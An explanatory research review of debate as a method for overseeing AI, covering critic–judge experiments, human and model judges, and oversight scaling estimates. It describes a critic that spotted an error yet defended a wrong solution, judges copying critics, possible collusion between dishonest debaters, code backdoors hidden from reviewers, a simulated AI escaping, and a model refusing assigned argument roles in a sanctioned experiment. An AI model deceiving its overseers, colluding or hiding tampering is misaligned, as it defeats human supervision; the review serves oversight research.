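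Any judge who approves at random has an expected J of 0, including the coin tosser and the judge who approves everything. The judge who checks scores 0.79 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.29. Measured by J, debate still significantly beat consultancy in all five pairings where it had raised macro-F1.

Plain accuracy also rose, by 11 percentage points in both puzzle pairings and eight in the larger Qwen pairing on code. Compared with "solution only", the mistakes in the table above imply gains of about 16, 18 and 10 points. These gains are much larger than those in earlier tests with assigned sides, which were usually a few points. The choice of measure matters more on mathematics, where debate with Qwen3.5-35B led consultancy by more than 15 points of macro-F1 but only 2.5 points of accuracy. Michael's objection therefore does not overturn the main result, but it is a good reason not to read a gain in macro-F1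 as a gain in accuracy.

### The critic–judge gap

Elasky and colleagues explain the successes and failures mainly by the critic–judge gap. To measure this gap, they treat the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict, calculate its macro-F1, and subtract the judge's score in the "solution only" format. The critic scores below come from their counts of the critics' right and wrong decisions.

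| Judge | Solution only | Critic | Critic–judge gap | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | +0.19 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | +0.18 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | +0.12 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.01 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 0.79 |

Debate helped only the judges whose critic was better than they were at checking solutions. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which judges improved. On the code problems, Qwen3-4B scored 13 points below its debater and Qwen3.5-35B scored nine points below its own, but debate helped only Qwen3.5-35B. The difference also can't be explained by debaters being better at checking solutions than at writing them, because this was true of every debater. It was true partly because a checker that approved every solution would be right as often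 as the proposer.

A second experiment on code supports the explanation. Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen transcripts but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The new judge scored 0.80 when it saw only the solution, and the benefit of one critique fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. The two judges scored almost the same with a critic present, so the benefit fell mainly because the stronger judge did better alone.

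Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both puzzle pairings used leading commercial models, and both failures involved smaller models on code, so general ability or the type of task may explain part of the pattern. Every judge also came from the same developer as its critic, which may have made the critic's reasoning easier for it to follow.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers measure the gap on a small set of labelled problems before using debate. That is practical for code with reliable tests. For a research plan that nobody can mark as right or wrong, the developer would have to assume that a gap measured on easier problems still holds.

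### Checking the critic or following it

Elasky and colleagues propose a second condition besides the gap, that the judge has to check the critic's claims. They had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge did its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge did so in at least 78% of its correct verdicts in every format. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67% with "solution only" to 31% after a debate and 16% after one critique. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61% with "solution only" to 53% after a debate and 25% after one critique. Elasky and colleagues conclude that these two judges summarised the critic's claims instead of checking them.

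The scores complicate this account. If gpt-oss-20B had simply adopted its critic's opinion, its score would have dropped to the critic's 0.73, but it stayed at 0.79. The three judges that appeared to check carefully all finished within about three points of their critics, which is also what would happen if they had copied them.

The June update includes more direct evidence of copying. It reports the judges' recall (the share of cases of a given kind that they label correctly) separately for debates where the critic was right and debates where it was wrong.

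| Judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Elasky and colleagues now take a less favourable view than in their preprint: they think the judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view, although the prompts told them to verify the solution themselves. The evidence is inconclusive because problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. They could test this by looking at the judge's verdicts on the same problems when it saw only the solution. The judge would do much better there if the critic's mistakes had misled it, and just as badly if the problems were simply hard.

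### A debate about trees

One of the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues publish in full shows how a judge can use a critic without following it. The programming problem gives two numbers, *n* and *s*. The program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if none exists. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.

The total is smallest when every other node is a child of the root. The root's subtree then has *n* nodes and the other *n* − 1 subtrees have one each, so the total is 2*n* − 1. But the proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*. For three nodes and a total of 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

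When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the solution, it traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the debate, it rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the correct minimum.

In the full transcript, however, the critic sided with the proposer. It had tested the program with two nodes and a total of 2, and wrongly recorded "Yes" as the correct output. While preparing its next speech, it worked out that the minimum was 2*n* − 1 and that the program might fail on this input. It then recalled its instructions to defend its position, and argued that the program was correct. The proposer had apparently read this reasoning, which appears in the transcript, because its reply dismisses the same input as an unrealistic edge case.

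The judge then tried three nodes and a total of 3, traced the program line by line, and found the error. It marked both the solution and the critic's assessment as wrong. Elasky and colleagues also publish a puzzle debate in full. In that debate, the critic again raised an objection, dropped it, and approved a wrong solution, but the judge took up the objection. The useful part of both debates was a doubt that the critic had decided not to press. A critic free to change its position could have told the judge about the problem openly.

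The published example of a judge ignoring its critic is also misleading. Elasky and colleagues write that the judge, gpt-oss-20B, imagined a special case for *n* = 0, but the program in the transcript contains it. The critic had misquoted the code, and the judge was right to dismiss its counterexamples. The judge went wrong when it accepted the proposer's formula, which gives 16 instead of 20 when *n* is 4. Three transcripts are too few to establish how often the judges checked the critic. Still, errors like these are a reason to be cautious about the checking rates, which rely on Claude Opus's labels, because no person has tested how reliable those labels are.

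### When the critic cannot be trusted

Michael also objected that a critic who may agree is not an adversary, which makes the format more like a "scaffolded grader" than a debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial, but they chose it as the fairest comparison with open consultancy. They plan to train models both in this format and in one where the debaters always oppose each other. Forcing a model to disagree has practical problems too. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that a planned experiment with non-programmers as judges was abandoned, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions.

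Still, the objection matters for supervision. In the original proposal the judge doesn't need to trust either debater, because each gains by exposing the other's errors. Here the judge benefits from a critic who is usually right and is trying to help. If a developer could rely on such a critic, the judge would be unnecessary. On code, the critic from the larger Qwen pairing scored 0.86 by itself, while its judge scored 0.83 after the debate. The developer needs the judge for cases where the critic is mistaken or dishonest, and the judges did worst in those cases.

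A dishonest critic could do the most damage by approving wrong solutions, which was already the critics' more common mistake in every pairing. The rewards that Elasky and colleagues describe for future training only partly discourage this. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and otherwise get nothing. If the judge decides who is wrong, two copies of a model could agree on a wrong solution without penalty whenever the judge misses the error.

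Experimenters could measure this risk by instructing a capable critic to approve wrong solutions and attack right ones. If the judge then did worse than when it saw the solution alone, adding the critic would have made supervision less safe. Elasky and colleagues list deliberately making this format fail among their next steps.

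## Human judges without expertise

Most judges so far have been language models, which Kenton and colleagues describe as stand-ins for human judges. But debate is supposed to help people supervise AI, and people may respond to arguments differently than models do. Carro and colleagues ran the largest experiment that used human judges and hid no text from them. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the model judges gained little or became less accurate. The benefit to people is probably real, but it is closer to ten percentage points than to the 16 measured. The questions also tested facts that people didn't know, rather than reasoning they couldn't follow.

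### Before and after one debate

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 507 responses. They excluded people who rushed or failed an attention check. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy, so nobody could get better with practice, and the instructions prohibited looking anything up. A debate went as follows:

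1. The participant chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants in each group chose the false one.
2. The participant chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.
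3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the specific statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.
4. The participant chose between the specific statements again.

The first choice between the specific statements is the direct-answering baseline. In the consultancy version, participants could question a single copy of the model.

### How much people gained

In the main debate group, 38 of the 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, an imbalance unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests). There is less evidence that these judges ended up more accurate than a coin toss, because the 95% interval for their final accuracy of 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%.

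The low starting score is also odd, since guessing would give 50%. The false statements were meant to be tempting, and people who were wrong about the general topic usually got the specific statement wrong too. In the main debate group, only nine of the 45 judges who were wrong about the topic started with the right answer, compared with 29 of the other 47. But the other groups in the experiment started at 50–52%, so this group was probably also unlucky. That would exaggerate the gain, because a group with more wrong answers has more to correct. If the 23 judges who changed their minds had switched at random, the group would have gained about four right answers. It gained 15, so luck can explain only part of the improvement.

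Two more groups help settle this. Like the main group, their members read a debate and gave a verdict alone. They then discussed it with other people or with two models. The table shows their verdicts before any discussion.

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
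| Debate, later discussed with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Together, the debate groups improved their accuracy by about ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 16. The interval for their final accuracy is 53% to 64%, which excludes 50%. Both intervals were calculated as if the judges were independent, but many judges saw the same topics, so the true intervals are probably a little wider.

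The advantage over consultancy is less certain because only 80 people had a consultant. Final accuracy was ten points higher with debate, but the 95% range is about −2 to 22. With a consultant, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly, whereas in the main debate group it rose from 58 to 68.

Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and took each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65% when more confident judges had more weight. The 62.5% is close to the 63% expected from three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' overall tendency, so it would lower accuracy if debate left most of them wrong. Discussing the debate in a chat room with other people didn't improve accuracy any further.

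### Why most of the models did not gain

Before reading the debates, all eight model judges were at least 68% accurate, much more accurate than the people. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points and GPT-5.2 gained almost as many. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The starting scores explain much of the contrast between people and models. Across the three human debate groups, debate corrected 35% of wrong answers and made 16% of right answers wrong. By the earlier break-even arithmetic, a judge with these rates would gain nothing if it was already right 69% of the time. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 4 would have lost about eight points. It lost six, so it was no worse than people at judging these debates, and GPT-5.2 was clearly better. Gemma would have lost only two points instead of 25, so its starting score can't explain its result. Its errors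 came mostly from debates in which the case for the true statement came second.

The runs in which Carro and colleagues told the models what to believe about the general topic allow a closer comparison with people. Half of these runs used the true belief and half the false one, which lowered the five commercial models' average accuracy before the debate to 50–54%. After the debate, GPT-4o rose from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, about as much as people did. The other three changed by less than two points. A lower starting score therefore leaves room for debate to help a model, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because these averages combine runs that started mostly right with runs that started mostly wrong.

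The wording of the prompts may also have affected the models' results. Before the debate, a model could use its general knowledge to answer. The prompt for the final verdict restricted it to its earlier answer and the arguments, with the instruction "Do not rely on general knowledge". Carro and colleagues do not print a separate version for judges without an assigned belief. If those judges got the same prompt, some of their losses may come from following it. Only the final prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so some of GPT-5.2's gain could come from longer reasoning.

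The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* refers to changes in accuracy. People still finished at 59% accuracy, far below Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell to 79%. A developer who wanted accurate verdicts on these questions would do better with the model, provided the model could be trusted.

### A gap in knowledge

Most of the specific statements in this experiment are isolated facts. In one pair, the supercomputer Frontier was either the first public exascale computer or the first public petascale computer. In another, the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, either set an energy record or never produced any plasma. A judge can't work out the answer by reasoning from the question and has to decide which debater to believe, when neither can prove their claim during the debate. The experiment therefore tests a knowledge gap much more than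 a reasoning gap.

The judge's general knowledge can still help. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater mentions that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and its opponent replies that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. Anyone who has heard of Concorde can see who is right without following the rest of the argument. The opponent had little choice, because all its arguments had to fit the general false statement. Without that restriction, a dishonest debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the American policy, which would have been much harder for a non-expert to catch. Human judges may therefore have gained more from debate than they would have against a liar free to choose a more defensible position.

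Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. One of the general statements they count as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

Human judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy less well than it had in the hidden-text setting. Among verdicts in which people were at least 75% confident, 94% were right in Khan and colleagues' study, compared with 74% in Carro and colleagues'. The two studies asked about confidence differently, but a person who can rely on verified quotations has better reason to feel sure. Khan and colleagues' judges had also practised on seven batches of questions over five weeks. Michael and colleagues recommend training human judges in calibration and giving them continuous feedback, and a developer would presumably do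 that with its own supervisors. Results from one-time participants recruited through a survey website may underestimate what such judges can do.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit on claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question both. Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and each group gained seven points. Over 448 consultancies, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time.

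These judges started well above chance, so an unlucky start can't explain their gain. But Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources to cite, which makes the experiment closer to the hidden-text setting. The experiment also gives no sign that people are better judges than models, since model judges without an assigned personality finished at 69.8%, almost exactly the same as the people.

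### Trusting the model instead

A person who improves with the model's help may still do worse than one who simply accepts the model's answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. The researchers gave 192 people hard questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew the model was usually but not always right. All could chat with the model before answering. Half also read its arguments for both answers, a setup the researchers call a one-turn debate.

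| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model and read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| People who only chatted with the model | 69% |

The experimenters chose questions that they expected people to answer little better than chance without help. People therefore probably gained a lot from the model, but neither group beat the model alone, and the people who only chatted did significantly worse than it.

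Arguments for both answers may help supervision in a way that the overall score doesn't show. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that they made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, which are the cases in which a developer needs a human judge. Similarly, in the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, the judges caught more of the model's errors but also rejected more of its right answers. The two versions of the paper differ on which model took part, with GPT-3.5 Turbo given in the 2026 version and GPT-4 in the 2025 version.

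Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could consult a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the MMLU questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the message counts alone don't establish this explanation. If it is right, though, people did better with the model without checking its reasoning, and the advantage would disappear once the model knew everything its users did.

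### Non-programmers judging code

Code would be a better test of whether people can follow reasoning they couldn't produce themselves. David Rein, who led the work on GPQA, tried this with colleagues at New York University and described the outcome in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. The judges were five people with no programming experience, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' debates. They saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which one the program would produce. They could question the models and search the web.

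| Pilot | Debaters | Right with debate | Right with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems (HumanEval) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder problems (APPS) | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Debate did slightly worse than consultancy, with 16 out of 20 against 19 out of 20, but the difference could easily be chance. Rein says he does not consider this a negative result for debate. The pilots were meant to imitate an expert system that can fool a layperson, but consultants who argued for the wrong answer almost never fooled the judge. The experiment therefore did not create the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

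Some of the false arguments were very weak. One program counts the sentences that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer, 1, claimed that the text met the condition through the program's "abstract logic", but the judge wasn't persuaded. Another judge reported working through a program step by step without help, so the gap in expertise was smaller than the experimenters had intended.

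Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same program, which appears to convert numbers to another base. It subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, so when given 8 and base 3, it goes through 8, 5 and 2, records a remainder of 2 each time, and returns 222 instead of the correct conversion, 22. A judge who trusts the program's apparent purpose will choose 22, even though tracing the steps to find the actual output takes only simple arithmetic. The post doesn't state which output the answer key marked as correct.

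Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. It argued for wrong answers more readily on harder problems, but the honest debater made many more mistakes on them. The team gave each debater a step-by-step record of the program running, altered where necessary to fit the wrong answer, but this helped only a little.

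The judges also rarely used the search engine, averaging fewer than two searches per debate. In several cases a judge searched only for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside that program. The lack of searching worried Rein because a capable liar could invent false but consistent rules for the programming language. A judge who doesn't know the language can only catch such a lie by checking an outside source.

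### Graduate-level science and mathematics

No published experiment appears to have tested whether non-experts can judge debates between AI models on GPQA or on mathematics problems. In physics debates from 2020, both the debaters and the judges were people. The nearest case in mathematics, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), uses human adjudicators who are experts. Models wrote and criticised answers to 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics, and other models judged the disputed claims. When those judges were not unanimous, a human adjudicator decided. The adjudicators all had a Master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science, and they could use any tool and skip questions outside their competence.

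GPQA is still hard enough for an experiment with non-experts. If about a quarter of the judges changed their answers, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, roughly 200 verdicts would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gain. The same chance of detecting a five-point gain would require about 800.

Choosing a debater would be harder. The best models now answer nearly all of GPQA Diamond correctly, so a judge could hardly do better than always accepting their answers, and the models would make too few errors to show whether people can catch them. Experimenters could assign one debater the wrong answer and hide which answer the model prefers, but they would then need a model that defends falsehoods well. Rein suggests training models to mislead for this purpose.

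## How far ahead of the judge the debaters can be

Debaters can only help a judge if they are better than it at something, but the judge must still be able to follow what they write. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate therefore works best when the debaters are clearly ahead of the judge but not too far ahead. Several results fit this idea, though nobody has tested it directly. The idea also works poorly if "ahead" means a single measure of general ability, because a judge can be bad at answering a question and still good at following a dispute about it.

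### Why there might be a middle range

A judge as capable as the debaters would probably think of most of their arguments on its own, and it makes few errors for them to correct. A weaker judge makes more errors, but it is also worse at recognising which debater is right. The figures below are invented. As before, the gain is the share of all answers that debate corrects minus the share that it changes from right to wrong.

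| Judge | Right alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as able as the debaters | 90% | 30% | 4% | −0.6 points |
| Moderately weaker | 70% | 40% | 8% | +6.4 points |
| Much weaker | 55% | 30% | 30% | −3.0 points |

The weakest judge here is as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Its accuracy falls by only three points because it started only slightly above chance.

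Carro and colleagues see this pattern in the 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues, where the weakest judge and the judge identical to the debaters both lost accuracy, and one of the two judges in between gained a little. They interpret their own results similarly. Their debater was always the same model, so only the judge's ability varied. They suggest that Claude Sonnet 4, which became less accurate, may have been too close to the debater in ability, and that the small open models were too weak to evaluate the debater's arguments. Human judges benefited, and those who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the rest. Low confidence might indicate a larger gap between judge and debater, but the difference in gains could easily be chance.

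Two of their results are hard to explain this way. GPT-5.2 is newer and generally more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so it was probably closer to the debater in capability. If closeness caused Claude Sonnet 4's loss, GPT-5.2 should have lost accuracy too, but it became more accurate. People also knew fewer of the answers beforehand than the small model Gemma-3-4B did, so by that measure they were further behind the debater, yet they gained from debate while Gemma lost heavily.

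This is probably because answering and judging draw on different abilities. Gemma's training data probably included many of the relevant facts, but its verdicts depended heavily on which argument came first. Most of the human judges knew little about the topics but could still notice when one debater had no reply to the other. Perhaps a judge can know far less than the debaters as long as it isn't too much worse at following an argument. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that the critic's advantage in spotting wrong solutions predicted which judges benefited, but the gap in solving problems did not.

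Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly and because people differ from models in more than capability.

### From general ability to skill at oversight

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Every model plays both roles against every other model and receives a separate Elo rating for each role. On their scale, a player with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance of winning.

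For general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. They then related a model's general score, *g*, to its skill in each role:

- Below a threshold *g*₁, skill is constant, because the model cannot play the game at all. A toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess.
- Between *g*₁ and a second threshold *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line with slope *α*. If *α* is 0.5, another 100 points of general ability bring 50 points of skill.
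- Above *g*₂, skill is constant again, because the model already plays as well as the game allows. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

This pattern was checked on a simple counting game in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. Models wrote programs to play it. The programs' ratings stayed low for weak models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the winning strategy. The results fit the pattern less closely among the weaker models.

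If judging debates has a lower threshold of this kind, a judge below it would judge no better even after becoming somewhat more capable in general. That would be one way to describe Gemma 7B's failure in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues.

### The debate game

In the debate version, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdini. Engels and colleagues based the format on Kenton and colleagues' and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. For QuALITY and BoolQ, they hid the source article from the judge. TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA have no article, so the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The main results come from TruthfulQA, so they concern a capability gap.

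Engels and colleagues tested thirteen models as debaters and judges, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of ChatGPT-4o. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Results were much the same on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ more capable models were not much better in either role. They consider the findings promising because an overseer might keep up even with extremely persuasive debaters.

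In Engels and colleagues' fitted lines, a given judge is about as accurate with stronger debaters as with weaker ones. A stronger model argues better for both the truth and the falsehood, and they say they expected these effects to cancel. The flat line is less reassuring than it sounds, because the judge doesn't benefit from the debaters' extra ability.

More capable judges may do better simply because they are more likely to know the answer before the debate starts. Engels and colleagues compared judges with one another, not with the same judges answering alone, so their results show which models give more accurate verdicts but not whether debate improved those verdicts.

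### A success rate of 51.7%

From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find one hidden opponent among six players through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
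| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Elasky and colleagues mention that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but its estimated rate is 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. By contrast, Engels and colleagues note that random players almost never win the other games.

The estimates also allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Two steps with a 72% chance each succeed together only 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues picked the number of steps that gave the best result for each game. Even so, the estimates generally fell as the gap widened, and the estimate for debate approached 50%.

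The strongest model in the experiment had a general score of 1377 and the weakest 1103, a difference of 274 points. To estimate the result for a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues extended their straight lines and assumed that skill would not level off. The 51.7% is therefore a projection from small samples, and a difference of a few percentage points from 50% means little.

Their code game also showed a widening gap, but it had no second debater to point out faults. A model altered a working program so that it would fail on one chosen input, and a reviewer who could read the whole program had to judge whether it had been tampered with. The attackers' ratings rose faster with general ability than the reviewers' did, because stronger attackers more often produced a tampered program that still passed its normal tests. When the tampering worked, reviewers were no worse at detecting it in programs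 altered by stronger models. A model trained to avoid detection might improve at both writing working code and hiding the tampering.

### When the advisers settle the dispute themselves

One response to a judge who can't follow a debate is to give it less to decide. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the two debaters with two consultants who try to find the right answer together:

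1. Two different models answer a question independently and explain their reasoning. The experimenters keep only questions on which they disagree and one of them is right.
2. Each consultant reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict, and states who has the stronger case on each. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and says how confident it is.
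4. They repeat this for up to five turns and stop as soon as they agree.
5. A weaker judge reads the outcome and gives the final answer. It may reject an answer on which both consultants agree.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 cases from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering more than 100 subjects. The judges saw the full question and all the options, and the consultants had no extra source to quote. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

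| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads both consultants' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Consultants resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

On average, these judges gained nothing from the debaters' arguments. Their accuracy was 30 points higher with debate than without it, but the judge alone had to choose among all the options, while the debates narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was right. The judges did no better than the 50% they would have scored by picking between those two at random.

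Collaboration did better, though not quite as well as always believing the stronger consultant, which a supervisor could do only if they knew which one was stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each consultant started with the right answer about half the time, so following either one would score about 50%. Across its 12 conditions, collaboration averaged about 59% and debate 42%. The consultants' discussion evidently moved them towards the truth more often than away from it.

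To see how the judge's ability affected the results, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the first pair of consultants. They ranked the three judges on each dataset by their accuracy alone. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7 points with the middle judge and 2.8 points with the strongest. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict that only confuses weaker ones.

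These differences are small for the amount of data. Each rank covers 367 questions, and if the two methods gave different results on 40% of them, a difference would have to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. The ranking is also shaky. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini was ranked as weaker than Gemma-3-4B because it got two fewer of the 126 questions right.

### Why the weakest judge gained most

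At first sight this contradicts the other experiments, in which the weakest judges gained least. The difference is in what the judge had to do. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues express the result roughly as follows:

**accuracy ≈ share of questions on which both consultants end up right + share still in dispute × judge's accuracy on those**

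The method works with a weak judge because the judge decides few of the questions. If 4% remain in dispute, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one raises accuracy by only two percentage points.

The result of a debate depends entirely on the judge's accuracy in disputes. Jiang and colleagues assume in their theory that this accuracy falls to 50% as the judge's ability falls to zero. Gemma-3-4B came close to that in practice, scoring between 41% and 52% after debates in all six conditions, much as it did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. The same model scored up to 74% with collaboration. The minimum level of ability seen elsewhere therefore seems to apply to judges who must weigh opposing arguments, while a judge who only has to accept an agreed answer can fall below it without much loss of accuracy.

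But that gives up most of the supervision. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are generally honest and reason reliably. If both consultants settle on a wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap, the judge will almost certainly approve it. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges scored about 38% after GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 collaborated, but 57–58% when they read the two models' separate arguments. Across the three datasets, GPT-4o switched to the other answer in 86% of its recorded moves, so the outcome depended largely on whether Claude was right.

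The consultants' stated confidence gave little warning of such mistakes. Jiang and colleagues converted "high", "medium" and "low" confidence into probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%, and measured the squared error. A consultant that always claimed high confidence would score 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. The actual averages were fairly close to this, at 0.07 to 0.14 for right choices and 0.41 to 0.55 for wrong ones.

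The same experiment also suggests that debate can fail when the questions are too hard, even with the same models. After debates, GPT-4o-mini was right on 64% and 69% of the GPQA questions, depending on the pair of debaters, but on only 35% and 33% of those from Humanity's Last Exam. It may not have been able to follow the arguments. But leading models at the time answered only about 20–40% of that exam correctly, so the debater with the right answer may sometimes have guessed it and had no sound argument for it.

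### Beyond the gaps that anyone has tested

Experimenters could test whether debate helps most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. They would take many judges from the same model family and measure how well each answers the questions alone and how well it can check a single disputed step. They would then show all the judges the same debates, and repeat the test with weaker and stronger debaters. If the hypothesis is right, the benefit of debate should rise and then fall as the judges get weaker, and the judges' ability to check a single step should predict where the fall begins. Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a stronger judge and the benefit shrank, but that covers only the end of the range where judge and critic are close in ability.

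Even a complete test of this kind would leave out the case that debate was proposed for, in which the debaters know or understand more than all human experts. No experiment has tested that case, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no current set-up can fully reproduce it. Every gap tested so far is between two existing models or between a model and people without expertise. Leading models now outscore individual experts on GPQA, but people wrote the questions and worked out the answers. Experimenters need answers within human reach because they can't score a judge's verdicts without knowing which debater was right. The exceptions are problems such as code and formal proofs, where a program can check an answer that no person could have found.

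The trends measured so far may not continue. In the debates of Engels and colleagues, stronger debaters did not make judges less accurate because honest and dishonest debaters improved together. Dishonest debaters could gain an advantage if the true explanation became too difficult for the judge while the false one remained easy to believe.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. A debater with that kind of understanding might know the answer but have no argument for it that a judge could check. The debates so far have mostly concerned facts and derivations that an expert could explain in a few hundred words.

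Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between debaters and judge widens, but they assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power grow gradually. On this view, debate only has to work across one gap at a time, so developers can prepare for the next few increases in scale, test their methods at each stage, and leave superintelligence for later work.

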